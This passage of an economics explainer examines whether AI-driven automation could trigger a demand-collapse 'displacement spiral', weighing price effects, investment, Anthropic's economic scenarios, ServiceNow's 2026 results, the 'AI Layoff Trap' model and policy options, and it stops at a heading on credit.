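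The labour share gives some idea of whether companies pass on the savings or their owners keep them. In the $100 economy, saving $10 of wages lowers the labour share from 60 to about 56 percent if companies pass it all on in lower prices, and to 50 percent if the owners keep it. In the note, the labour share falls from 56 to 46 percent, a drop large enough to suggest that owners keep most of the savings. Krugman's reply is therefore stronger against the note's stories about individual industries than against its figure for the whole economy.

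Falling prices also make people's savings buy more, which leaves them richer and more willing to spend. Economists call this the Pigou effect, and Tyler Cowen mentioned it in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* If prices fall by 10 percent, $20,000 in the bank buys as much as about $22,200 did before. But a $300,000 mortgage also becomes equivalent to about $333,000 at the old prices. Lenders gain what borrowers lose, but lenders tend to spend less of each dollar, so the overall effect could be weak or even negative. Krugman similarly wrote that AI could cause a recession if the people and companies it hurt were deeply in debt, but he saw no evidence that they were.

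Consumer prices were still rising in late 2026, contrary to the assumption in these replies that they would fall. AI may have slowed the rise, but any effect was too small to stand out.

### The fees that AI agents remove

Much of the note describes AI agents saving people money, which is hard to fit with a collapse in spending. The agents shop around for insurance every year, so insurers lose the 15 to 20 percent of premiums they used to earn from customers who renewed without comparing prices. New delivery apps pass 90 to 95 percent of the delivery fee on to drivers. Home buyers pay much smaller commissions, and the AI agents avoid card fees.

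Barro added that the resulting spending would often have no visible connection to AI. A family that pays less for insurance might renovate its home or send the children to summer camp for six weeks instead of three. Counting only the business that estate agents and travel companies lose would miss this new spending.

Michael Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (2026) turns this argument into a rival scenario with the same fictional date as the note. In it, agents handle taxes, insurance, travel and subscriptions, saving a typical household $4,000 to $7,000 a year. Home buyers save $8,400 each on 5 million sales, or $42 billion a year, and spend it on furniture and renovations. Bloch invented these figures for the story, so they show only how the argument would work if the savings were large.

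Every fee is also somebody's income, however, so the effect of lower fees on demand depends on who was receiving them. When a delivery platform or a card company loses profits to drivers and diners, money moves from shareholders to people who spend more of it, the reverse of the shift in the ghost GDP argument. If shareholders spend 20 cents of each extra dollar and the recipients spend 90 cents, each $10 billion moved this way adds $7 billion to consumption. But an estate agent's commission is mostly pay for work. If home buyers keep it, they gain what the agents lose, and total spending may hardly change.

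The savings are also small compared with the shift of income in the note. With about 130 million American households, Bloch's figures come to between $520 billion and $910 billion a year, or 1.6 to 2.8 percent of GDP. In the note, the fall in the labour share moves 10 percent of GDP from workers to owners. Even if the savings came entirely out of profits, they would undo less than a third of that. Citrini Research's scenario includes these savings, which work against the collapse but are probably too small to prevent it.

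### New things to buy

Cowen's main reply was that rapid progress in AI would create "incredible things you can spend your money on". People might be tempted to hold on to their money while prices fell, but he expected the new products to tempt them more. He thought this would be true even of people who lost their jobs and could not find new ones, since they might at least buy better seeds for their vegetable gardens.

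A tempting product, though, can only lead someone without an income to use up savings faster. New products matter more for owners, who have money they aren't spending. If AI makes longer lives or much better medicine available, owners may well consume a larger share of their profits.

Cowen also appealed to Say's law. He argued that if AI companies earn billions, prices must be low enough for most people to buy a lot, because otherwise the revenue would have no source. This doesn't quite follow, since the revenue can come from other businesses. The company in the note that spends $20 million on AI pays for it with the wages it has saved, so no household has to buy AI. The company still needs customers for its own product, but they could be fewer or poorer than before.

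Imas borrows the example of lighting from the economist Luis Garicano, and it gives some support to both sides. The real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not buy 40,000 times as much. One reader replied to Imas that the increase per person was about 13,000 times. If so, people bought far more light but spent only about a third as much on it. They spent the rest on other things, many of which did not exist in 1800.

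### A model in which output halves

Imas's model shows how these replies fit together. In it, people's spending has two parts. The first is baseline consumption, which is what people buy regardless of their current income. It rises as AI makes goods cheaper, but only up to a ceiling, because people eventually have enough toasters and cars. The second part depends on income. Workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn, and owners spend 20 cents.

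Companies produce only what people buy. Every dollar someone spends becomes another person's income, and that person spends part of it. Output therefore equals baseline consumption divided by one minus the average marginal propensity to consume (MPC).

Before AI, the labour share is 60 percent, so the average MPC is 0.62 (0.6 times 0.9, plus 0.4 times 0.2). Baseline consumption is 38, and output is 38 divided by 0.38 (1 minus 0.62), or 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. The average MPC drops to 0.235, baseline consumption rises only to about 40, and output falls to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

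This result depends on there being no investment, so whatever the owners save drops out of the economy. It also depends on people having nearly enough already. When prices fall by 30 percent, the same money buys 43 percent more, but baseline consumption in the example rises by only about 5 percent.

In Imas's extension, adding investment makes the fall in output worse, because companies with fewer customers need fewer machines. Investment starts at 15 percent of output. After the labour share collapses, keeping output at 100 would take investment of more than 50 percent of output, and interest rates would have to drop a long way to make that attractive. If rates reach a floor first, output settles at about 37. That figure is consistent with companies continuing to invest 15 percent of their sales as those sales shrink.

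### The note's labour share in the same model

A labour share of 5 percent is far below anything in the note. Imas did not apply the model to the note's fall from 56 to 46 percent. The last three rows of the table show the results of putting those shares into the simpler version of the formula, with the same MPCs and with baseline consumption set so that output starts at 100.

| | Labour share | Average MPC | Baseline consumption | Output |
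|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imas, before AI | 60% | 0.62 | 38 | 100 |
| Imas, after AI | 5% | 0.235 | 40 | 52 |
| The note, 2024 | 56% | 0.592 | 40.8 | 100 |
| The note, 2028, no effect from prices | 46% | 0.522 | 40.8 | 85 |
| The note, 2028, baseline consumption up 17% | 46% | 0.522 | 47.8 | 100 |

If neither prices nor investment offset the note's shift in income, output falls by about 15 percent, more than three times the drop in the recession of 2007–2009. The $100 economy lost almost the same amount, for the same reason, when $10 moved to profits and the interest rate didn't change.

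A rise of about 17 percent in baseline consumption would cancel the fall. If people kept spending the same number of dollars on baseline consumption, prices would need to drop by about 15 percent to produce that rise, which is also the drop in the cost of living by 2027 in Bloch's scenario. If people were as close to having enough as they are in Imas's example, even a 30 percent drop in prices would not cancel the fall. New products could also cancel it if they led the owners to spend 33 cents of each dollar instead of 20.

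The past quarter-century is a rough test of the formula. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, the labour share has fallen by about 11 points since 2000, slightly more than the total fall in the note. Without offsets, the formula implies that a fall this large would cut output by 18 percent. But the American economy grew, so investment, government deficits, rising share prices and new products together evidently filled the gap. The fall was spread over 26 years, though, compared with about four in the note. Falling interest rates probably also helped a lot. The Federal Reserve's rate was above 6 percent in late 2000 and close to zero for about nine of the years since.

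Imas thinks AI probably won't make the economy shrink, partly because the labour share would have to collapse, while even fast AI progress would leave people with work that needs physical presence or trust. But in his own example, a much smaller fall is enough. With baseline consumption at 40, output drops below 100 as soon as the labour share falls below 57 percent, only three points from where it started.

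His other reasons are better. People have always found new things to want, and companies with money to invest can create products for those who can still pay. He also expects political pressure to lead to measures such as a public wealth fund before GDP starts to fall. He concludes that weak demand could hold AI-driven growth towards the low end of current forecasts without turning it negative, which is a more modest and more plausible worry than the note's.

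### Too little saving instead of too much

Output can also fall for nearly the opposite reason, which is that automation leaves the economy with too little saving. Imas describes a model of this by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*. In the model, people work when young, save part of their wages, and live on those savings when old. Their savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings.

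Some of the workers write software. When software starts to last longer, demand for programmers rises at first and the economy booms. But old code piles up, and companies need fewer people to write new code. Programmers move into services that machines can't provide, and wages fall there too. Young workers then earn less and save less, so the stock of capital shrinks, which lowers wages further.

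In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. The capital stock ends up 65 percent smaller and wages 25 percent lower. When people save much more of their income, the same technology leaves them permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so it provides little evidence about a crisis in 2028.

The comparison shows that the danger depends on which owners receive AI's profits, which the note leaves open. Retired people who live off their investments will spend much of the money, so the danger is too little saving, but if the profits go to billionaires or companies that hold on to them, the danger is too little spending. Both groups own shares, so a shift of income from workers to owners could lead to either problem.

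### Anthropic's scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. In the most extreme, the labour market is much like the one in Citrini's note, but the economy has an enormous boom instead of a slump. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares each scenario with an economy in which AI has no effect.

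| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment among white-collar workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
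| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of the tasks that white-collar workers did in 2025 and creates no new ones for them. Unemployment is 11.9 percent, higher than the note's 10.2 percent, yet GDP is growing by more than 15 percent a year.

This is not evidence against the note, because the model leaves out the link in dispute. Korinek and colleagues write that it cannot produce a feedback in which job losses weaken demand and cause more job losses. In the model, companies sell whatever they can produce, and people are unemployed because wages adjust slowly and because a software engineer can't easily become an electrician. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the scenarios for general readers, also lists disruptions to demand among the omissions. The model also leaves out the extra demand from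 building data centres, which would work in the opposite direction.

The assumption matters most for workers outside offices. In the note, laid-off professionals crowd into service jobs and push down pay there. In the extreme scenario, by contrast, pay outside white-collar work is 33.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, because cheaper office work raises demand for everything that goes with it. Faster designs and permits, for example, mean more construction projects and more work for builders, but only if customers order the buildings.

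Still, the scenario shows that a falling labour share can do less harm than the note suggests. Workers as a group earn about as much as they would without AI, so they have no reason to spend less overall. Suppose the economy could produce $100 without AI and about $132 with it. Owners receive almost all of the extra $32, and with an MPC of 0.2 they consume about $6 of it. If nobody invested the other $26, output would fall far short of what the economy could produce, but the shortfall would be measured from $132 rather than $100.

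The result depends on how easily companies can add chips, power stations and other capital. When Korinek and colleagues make this much harder, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21.3 percent higher instead of 32.4 percent, and the labour share is 41.2 percent. Workers' total income is then about 17 percent lower than it would be without AI. Adding weak demand to that case might bring the model's results much closer to the note's scenario.

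### Whether AI investment can fill the gap

Most of the other offsets depend on investment, which was high in 2026. In February, Citadel Securities put AI capital spending at $650 billion, or 2 percent of GDP. By late October, the 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone totalled as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Bayraktar cites official figures showing that investment in data centres grew at an annual rate of more than 22 percent in the first quarter.

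If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20, as in Imas's figures, moving 10 percent of GDP from workers to owners lowers consumption by 7 percent of GDP, or about $2.3 trillion a year. If owners spend 40 cents instead, consumption falls by 5 percent of GDP, or about $1.6 trillion. To offset these losses on its own, AI investment would have to rise by an amount equal to 2.5 to 3.5 times its early 2026 level.

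If the labour share has fallen by about three points since 2024, the same calculation puts the gap so far at about 2 percent of GDP, roughly equal to AI investment. But much of that investment doesn't support American demand, because most of the equipment is imported. Rising share prices also helped consumers keep spending for most of the year, so the actual gap was smaller than this estimate.

Companies could in principle invest far more, if only to keep replacing their chips. But once spending levels off, $2.3 trillion of equipment a year has to bring in at least that much revenue each year. Companies in the note's scenario could afford to pay that much for AI, because a ten-point fall in the labour share saves them about $3.3 trillion in wages. But they would keep paying only if their own customers bought enough to keep the AI in use.

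Albrecht quoted another critic's remark that investing in AI makes sense only if people have the income to buy what it produces. That is probably right over many years, but the investment boom could continue well after consumers start to cut back, because investors can be wrong about future sales for a year or two and data centres take time to build.

The remark also supports the note more than Albrecht acknowledged. If investors need consumers, a fall in consumer spending will eventually reduce investment too. In Imas's extension, where investment follows sales, the note's shift in the labour share lowers output by about 21 percent instead of 15. Nobody knows yet how AI investment would respond to such a fall, because consumers and AI companies both spent heavily for most of 2026. Krugman's example of the 1990s technology boom is only partly reassuring, because the boom caused no recession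 while it lasted but did cause one when it ended.

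## Whether weak demand makes firms automate more

If nothing replaces the lost spending, the economy goes into recession. Companies lay people off in every recession, and those people spend less, yet recessions end. For the displacement spiral to occur, weak sales must also lead companies to give AI the work of people they would otherwise have kept or rehired, so that the jobs are gone when customers return.

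Citrini Research gives two reasons to expect weak demand to make firms automate more. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy AI to protect their margins. They can also keep buying it in a slump because the money comes out of the wage bill. In the note's example, a company quadruples its AI budget while its total costs fall.

The point about budgets holds, but only for a while. If a company's AI budget quadruples relative to its sales, those sales would have to fall by more than three-quarters before its AI suppliers earned less than at the start. But once the company has replaced everyone it can, its AI budget rises and falls with its sales. An insurer with a tenth fewer claims to process needs about a tenth less AI. So AI spending could keep growing through the first year or two of a slump, but probably not through a long one.

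The point about margins is harder to defend, and the note mostly supports it with a story about one company.

### ServiceNow's third quarter

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to manage IT requests and other office work. In the note, it charges by the "seat", or one licence per employee who uses the software, so customers that cut 15 percent of their staff also cancel 15 percent of their licences. In an invented headline for October 2026, growth in the value of ServiceNow's new contracts slows from 23 to 14 percent, the company cuts 15 percent of its own workforce, and its shares fall 18 percent. ServiceNow then spends the savings from those job cuts on the technology that is hurting its business.

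ServiceNow published its real results for the quarter on 28 October 2026. Its shares fell 26.95 percent the next day, losing roughly $42 billion of market value, according to EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Shares Fall 26.95% as Hagens Berman Probes cRPO Disclosures* (2026). The fall was larger than the one in the scenario.

ServiceNow's business was doing much better than its share price. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reported that revenue rose 20.5 percent to $4.11 billion, slightly above what analysts expected. A year earlier, ServiceNow (2025) had announced growth of 22 percent. Its operating margin shrank from 17 to 9.5 percent, which 24/7 Wall St. attributed to the cost of acquisitions. Adjusted earnings fell just short of forecasts. 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* attributed the shortfall mainly to lower interest income and to debt from buying the security company Armis.

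The outlook worried investors. ServiceNow expected growth in the revenue its customers are contracted to pay over the next twelve months to slow from 21 percent to 18.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Stock Falls $2.88 to Close at $99.37 on NYSE* (2026). If customers were cancelling licences, this would be one of the first figures to show it, because many software contracts run for years and revenue would fall later. But a company that had lost 15 percent of its licences would find it hard to grow by 20 percent, even if some of that growth came from acquisitions. ServiceNow also sells AI as well as competing with it, and it raised its 2026 target for new AI contracts to $1.7 billion.

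Even if the invented headline had come true, it would be weak evidence for the spiral. In the note, ServiceNow struggles because customers need fewer seats and rivals use AI to write cheaper software, neither of which depends on consumers being poorer. The customers also keep the licence fees they no longer pay. The sums are fairly small relative to the American economy. Chen, who published a model of the scenario in March 2026, puts the American revenue of software sold by the seat at about $300 billion a year. A 15 percent loss would be $45 billion, or about 0.14 percent of GDP.

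### The AI Layoff Trap

The note describes each company's response as rational and the combined result as catastrophic. Eight days after the note came out, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) published *The AI Layoff Trap*, which models how this could happen. They wanted to know why companies would still rush towards a catastrophe they can all foresee.

The model has N identical firms in one industry, each with the same number of tasks. A person does a task for a wage w, and AI does it for a lower cost c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so each additional task costs more to integrate than the one before. If a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, where k measures how difficult integration is overall.

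The workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their old pay from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on those products by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firm that automates the task keeps the whole saving s. But the industry's customers spread their money evenly over N firms, so it bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending, and its rivals bear the rest. This is a demand externality, like the smoke from a factory that mostly drifts over other people's houses. The firm goes on automating until the next task is no longer worth it, which is when s − ℓ/N = kα. The share it chooses is

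α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss, because between them they bear all of it. They would stop when s − ℓ = kα, and the share that is best for them jointly is

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

(Neither share can go below zero or above one.)

In the paper's numerical example, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their pay. With a wage of $1 per task, automating a task saves a firm 70 cents and removes 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 cents of spending from the industry. When there are very many firms, each bears almost none of that lost spending, so they automate twice as many tasks as would be best for them jointly.

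To illustrate the cost of this race, suppose k is 1, so that integrating the last task would cost a full wage.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks each firm automates | Change in profit, per dollar of original wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +6.1 cents |
| 2 | 52.5% | +4.6 cents |
| 7 | 65% | +1.6 cents |
| Very many | 70% | 0 |

A monopolist bears the whole loss of spending when it replaces workers, so it stops at 35 percent of them. With very many firms, 70 percent of workers lose their jobs, and the owners make the same profit as if nobody had bought any AI, because lost sales and integration costs cancel out the savings.

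Knowing this doesn't help the firms, because each one's best move is to automate up to its chosen share whatever the others do. Rivals' automation lowers a firm's revenue, but it doesn't change what the firm gains or loses by automating one more task. If the firms agreed to automate less, each would still gain by breaking the agreement. Better AI makes the race worse. If AI also raises output per task, each firm automates more in the hope of taking customers from the others, but these gains cancel out when they all do it.

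The factor of two depends heavily on how much of their pay displaced workers recover. The displaced Pennsylvania workers lost about a quarter of their pay, so η is 0.75. Each automated task removes only 12.5 cents of spending, and the jointly best share is 57.5 percent, not far below the 70 percent that firms choose. The note's product manager recovers only a quarter of her pay, which lowers the jointly best share to 32.5 percent.

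The main version of the model makes the extreme assumption that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax later in the paper. If owners spent 20 cents of each dollar of profit there, each automated task would remove about 26 cents of spending instead of 35, before counting integration costs. With many firms, though, the firms' choice would hardly change, because each would still bear almost none of the loss. The assumption therefore matters much more for how much demand falls, which is the note's subject, than for how much firms automate.

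### Why a basic income leaves automation unchanged

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine whether each of six policies closes the gap between the share that firms choose to automate and the share that is best for them jointly. Only a tax on automation closes it completely. The table applies their formulas to the same seven-firm example.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Jointly best share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
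| None | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 63.6% | 35% | 28.6 points |
| Four of the seven firms agree to hold back | 50% (members), 65% (others) | 35% | 15 and 30 points |
| Retraining doubles recovered pay to 60% | 67.1% | 50% | 17.1 points |
| Tax of 30 cents per automated task | 35% | 35% | None |

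A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether they have a job or not. It raises firms' sales, but replacing one more worker still saves a firm 70 cents and costs it 5 cents of its own sales, so the firm makes the same choice. The payments could even make things slightly worse, because higher sales attract new firms and the gap grows with the number of firms.

A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. A firm that keeps 70 percent of its profits still makes the most money by doing whatever it would have done without the tax. The automation tax works because a firm pays it on each task it automates, so the tax affects each decision to automate. At 30 cents, it equals the part of the 35-cent loss that falls on the other six firms.

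In the table, retraining makes firms automate slightly more but narrows the gap, because automation does less harm when people find decent work afterwards. If retraining led to better-paid jobs than the old ones, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

Despite its place in this ranking, a basic income could still help against the displacement spiral. The spiral's problem is a shortage of customers with money, and a basic income gives customers money even if firms automate just as much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they are not judging every design. Payments that go only to people who have lost their jobs raise η, so they have the same effect as retraining in the table. To levy the automation tax, a government would have to find out how many tasks each firm had automated, which firms do not currently report. If only one country taxed automation,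 it might also drive automation abroad.

The "jointly best" share is also best only in the sense that it maximises the firms' combined profit. In the model, profits shrink because prices fall, and lower prices benefit anyone whose income hasn't fallen.

### What the model does not prove

The paper supports one part of the spiral, that companies won't hold back on automation to protect the customers they share. It gives no reason to think that weak demand makes them automate more. Its title makes it sound like support for the whole spiral, and it quotes the note's claim that the process has no natural brake.

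In the paper's model, the share of tasks a firm chooses to automate depends on the saving, the firm's share of the lost spending and the difficulty of integration, but not on the level of demand. If sales fell by half for some outside reason, profits would collapse, but each firm would automate the same share of its tasks as before. So although automation reduces demand in the model, weaker demand doesn't lead to more automation. A basic income doesn't change how much firms automate for the same reason. Anyone who uses that result against a basic income has to accept that the same equation leaves out the effect of weak demand on automation, which Citrini's argument depends on.

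The model also has only one round, in which all firms choose at the same time how much to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a version with several industries would produce reinforcing spirals, which seems plausible, but they don't build that version.

Output never falls in this economy either, because people or machines do every task and prices drop until customers have bought everything. Wages and profits can fall in dollars, but real GDP can't shrink as it does in the note's 2027 recession.

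The paper offers a way to tell whether the trap is real. Cheaper technology normally raises profits, so a fall in profits during mass layoffs would be hard to explain without the lost spending. This had not happened by the third quarter of 2026, when American corporate profits were still rising. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they identified a weakness in the economy rather than diagnosed a crisis.

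### Why a company would wait for a slump

The note's argument still requires a reason why weak sales would make a company replace staff. In the note's example, a company with revenue of $120 million earns a profit of $15 million before it replaces anyone. If revenue falls by 10 percent and costs don't change, profit drops to $3 million. Replacing staff with AI saves $15 million, which raises profit from $3 million to $18 million in the bad year, or from $15 million to $30 million in a good one. Because the saving is the same in both cases, a company that cares about profit has no reason to wait for weak sales.

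Some companies aren't waiting to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe how the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that he expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

Weak sales can make automation less attractive. Suppose it costs an insurer $1 million to set up an AI system that saves $10 on each claim. With 200,000 claims a year, the system pays for itself in six months. If weak sales reduce that to 100,000 claims, it takes a year, and the insurer might put it off.

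The note's link between weak demand and automation works only if companies pass up savings in good times and make them under pressure. This is plausible. Reorganising an office disrupts less work when there is less to do. Managers also dislike firing people and may avoid it until shareholders insist. In the note, boards are "demanding answers" after their companies' shares fall 40 to 60 percent. When orders return after a slump, a company that has laid people off can either recruit staff or rent AI that it can cancel the next month. If it isn't sure that the recovery will last, AI is the safer choice.

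Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found this pattern in earlier recessions. Their paper *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) studied routine occupations, such as clerical and factory work, whose tasks follow set procedures that machines can take over. They found that almost all the job losses in these occupations since the 1980s had happened in recessions, and that the jobs did not come back afterwards.

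In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared online job advertisements in American cities that the 2007–2009 recession hit hard with those in cities it hit less hard. Employers in the hard-hit cities started asking for more skills, and they were still doing so at the end of 2015, long after the worst of the unemployment had passed. Local investment in equipment rose along with the skill requirements. The effect was strongest in routine office jobs, the closest match in their data to the jobs in the note.

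This is the best evidence for the margin-pressure link, and it makes the link believable. It is weaker evidence that a slump increases total job losses. If a recession leads a company to replace its clerks in 2009 instead of 2012, the losses come three years earlier, but the total is the same. Earlier losses would still matter for the note, whose argument depends on jobs disappearing faster than people can find new ones. But the recessions in both studies ended, so the effect was not strong enough to keep them going, at least while governments and central banks were supporting the economy.

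AI adoption may also be less sensitive to recessions than the adoption of older technology was. Companies kept routine jobs in good years partly because automating them meant buying machines and rebuilding processes. If AI becomes cheap and easy to introduce, companies may automate as soon as they can, leaving few savings to make in a slump.

### A model with the feedback built in

Chen assumes that weak demand speeds up displacement and uses a coefficient, β, to set how strongly. Chen concludes that the creation of new work keeps the decline manageable unless the growth of AI's capabilities exceeds a threshold, above which the decline becomes self-reinforcing.

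The simulations use three rates of growth in AI capability. At 5 percent a year, the labour share drifts down much as it has for decades. At 20 percent, it falls substantially within ten years, and consumption ends up 5 to 12 percent lower if governments do nothing. At 40 percent, consumption falls by 15 to 30 percent. In Chen's table of past recessions, consumption fell by 5 percent in 2007–2009. The middle case has a similar or somewhat larger fall, but spread over a decade, while the crisis in the note unfolds in about two years.

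The threshold depends on a proof, and the proof as printed appears to show the opposite of what Chen writes. Proofs of this kind calculate a number called an eigenvalue, which tells what happens to a small disturbance. If the number is positive, the disturbance grows, and if it is negative, the disturbance dies away. Chen's eigenvalue is

−[d·f′ − ρ′ + β·c̄],

where d is how widely companies have adopted AI, f′ is how strongly AI progress displaces workers, ρ′ is the response of new work, and c̄ is workers' MPC. The feedback β is inside the brackets with a plus sign, and there is a minus sign in front of the brackets. A stronger feedback therefore makes the eigenvalue more negative, and the economy more stable.

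The problem is large under Chen's own parameter values, which are at most 0.80 for adoption, 0.15 for f′, 0.30 for β and 0.85 for c̄. The eigenvalue is −0.12 without feedback and about −0.375 with it, leaving out the term for new work, whose parameters are tiny. By this formula, the displacement spiral would stabilize the economy three times as fast. The only term that could make the economy unstable is the one for new work, which is supposed to be the remedy.

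A misplaced minus sign would be an obvious explanation, but deleting it doesn't clearly fix the result. Unless the term for new work is much larger than its parameters suggest, the number in the brackets would then also be positive for slow AI progress, which is Chen's manageable case. Chen refers readers to an online appendix for the full derivation, so the mistake may be only in the printed version. Until someone resolves this, the threshold is best treated as an assumption of the model.

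The simulations can be right even if the proof is wrong, but they depend on the value of β. Chen chose 0.30 to match how fast the labour share fell in earlier periods of rapid automation. That doesn't show that weak demand made companies automate, because the labour share could have fallen just as fast without any feedback if they had simply kept finding things to automate. In the model, the two MPCs must also add up to one, which gives owners an MPC of 0.15. Chen acknowledges that most estimates are between 0.30 and 0.40 and that using them would raise the threshold.

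Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different parameters. In the typical run, new work absorbed the displaced workers without a crisis. In about 14 percent of runs, demand fell more than 30 percent short. That share is close to the 10 to 15 percent probability van Geelen gave the note's scenario, but the similarity means little because Chen's result depends on the parameter ranges chosen for the model.

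On 1 December 2026, a different paper replaced the model under the same entry on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. The new paper is Meng and Chen's study of how much job loss the existing data can rule out, and its abstract doesn't mention a displacement spiral. The replacement doesn't prove the earlier model wrong, but it is a reason not to cite the model as Chen's current work.

### How strong the loop would have to be

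For the spiral to have no natural brake, each dollar of lost output must cause the loss of at least one more dollar. In Imas's figures, workers spend 90 cents of each dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. At a labour share of 56 percent, people therefore spend about 59 cents of the average dollar, so when output falls by a dollar, spending falls by another 59 cents. This happens in any recession, with or without AI, and by itself it dies out because each fall is smaller than the last.

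To keep the fall going, automation would have to remove the other 41 cents. Moving a dollar from wages to profits lowers spending by 70 cents, so each dollar of lost output would have to lead companies to move about 58 cents from wages to profits, on top of the wages lost because they produce less. In a recession like that of 2007–2009, when real GDP fell by 4 percent, the slump would have to lower the labour share by about 2.3 percentage points.

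That response is large but not impossible. The labour share fell by 0.9 points in the second quarter of 2026 alone, without a recession. The required response also grows as the spiral continues. At a labour share of 46 percent, people spend less of the average dollar, so companies would have to move 68 cents instead of 58. The note leaves out this effect, which would slow the spiral slightly.

A much weaker response would still make a recession about 50% deeper. If companies move only 20 cents from wages to profits for each dollar of lost output, the loop dies out, but a first loss of $1 grows to about $3.70 in total, compared with about $2.50 if weak demand has no effect on automation. These calculations leave out cheaper goods, higher investment, interest-rate cuts and government transfers, which would all reduce the totals.

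### Possible brakes

Citadel Securities stressed that the price of computing power can limit automation. If every company wants AI at once, chips and electricity run short and AI becomes more expensive. In the note's example, the company buys $15 million of additional AI and saves $30 million in wages, so the price of AI would have to double before the change stopped saving money. A shortage could double the price, but Chen assumes that the cost of AI falls by 30 percent a year, and if that is roughly right, a shortage would have to be severe to outweigh it. The price of computing power also limits automation most in a boom. In a slump, customers of all kinds buy less and computing power becomes easier to get, so its price would probably fall just when a high price might have saved some jobs.

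Falling wages slow automation by making workers cheaper relative to AI. In the example from *The AI Layoff Trap* with very many firms, a 20 percent wage cut lowers the saving per task from 70 to 50 cents, and firms automate 50 percent of their tasks instead of 70. Many more people keep their jobs, but all workers earn less. Counting what displaced workers recover, workers as a group receive about 52 cents for each dollar they used to earn, compared with 51 cents without the wage cut, so the cut preserves almost no spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make the same point about the extreme case, in which wages fall almost to the cost of AI and firms stop automating because they have nothing left to gain.

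Idle capacity discourages most kinds of investment, because a factory whose machines sit idle half the day doesn't order new ones. It probably discourages investment in AI less. Companies mostly rent AI and pay by usage, so they can start without a large purchase, and data centres with idle chips have a strong incentive to offer discounts. Idle capacity would be more of a deterrent where introducing AI requires expensive preparation, such as in a hospital that first has to rebuild its records.

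The remaining brake on layoffs would be a fall in AI investment. In the note, the largest technology companies keep spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres while the rest of the economy declines. That is $600 billion to $800 billion a year, about what the four largest planned for 2026, so AI investment in the scenario seems to hold steady. If weak sales or frightened lenders forced these companies to cut back, AI would improve more slowly and firms would eventually have fewer reasons to lay people off.

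But the cut would reduce demand before it slowed displacement. Builders and equipment makers would lose orders at once, though foreign chip makers would bear much of the loss. Meanwhile, companies could keep replacing workers with existing models, which many have not yet used for everything they can do.

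## How private credit and mortgages could deepen the fall

If companies move 20 cents from wages to profits for each dollar of lost output, a first loss of $1 grows to about $3.70 and then stops. For the loss to keep growing, each dollar of lost output would have to remove another 27 cents of spending, which Citrini Research suggests could come from the financial system. When borrowers can't repay, lenders lose money and lend less, so other people put off buying a car or opening a shop. Lenders also sell the assets borrowers pledged, which pushes down the prices of similar assets and leaves their owners poorer. If these effects removed only another 10 cents of spending per dollar, the total loss would be about $6.

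The recession in the note starts outside finance and is already under way when loans to software companies begin to default. Private credit and mortgages, which Citrini Research calls "financial accelerants", make it worse, though the scenario would still be a bad recession with an unusual cause without them.

### Who would have to be in debt

Krugman thought AI could cause a recession only if those who lose from it were so deep in debt that they cut their spending by much more than the winners raised theirs. He saw no evidence of this.

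Suppose two engineers each lose $40,000 a year of take-home pay. The first has no mortgage and used to save $30,000 a year, so by no longer saving she can limit her spending cut to $10,000. The second has no savings to reduce and still owes the same mortgage payment, so she has to cut her other spending by the full $40,000. If owners receive each $40,000 as profit and spend 20 cents of each dollar, they spend $8,000 more. That offsets most of the first engineer's cut, but total spending still falls by $32,000 in the second case.

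Debt therefore makes the problem much worse, but Krugman goes too far in treating it as the only route to a recession. The $100 economy had no debt, yet it still ran short of buyers when interest rates didn't change.

He was also too quick to say there was no evidence, since many software companies that private-equity firms bought around 2021 are heavily in debt. But company debt matters less for his argument than household debt, because lenders can take over a company that can't pay, reduce its debt and keep it running, while a family that can't pay has to cut back or lose its home.

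### From software loans to life insurers

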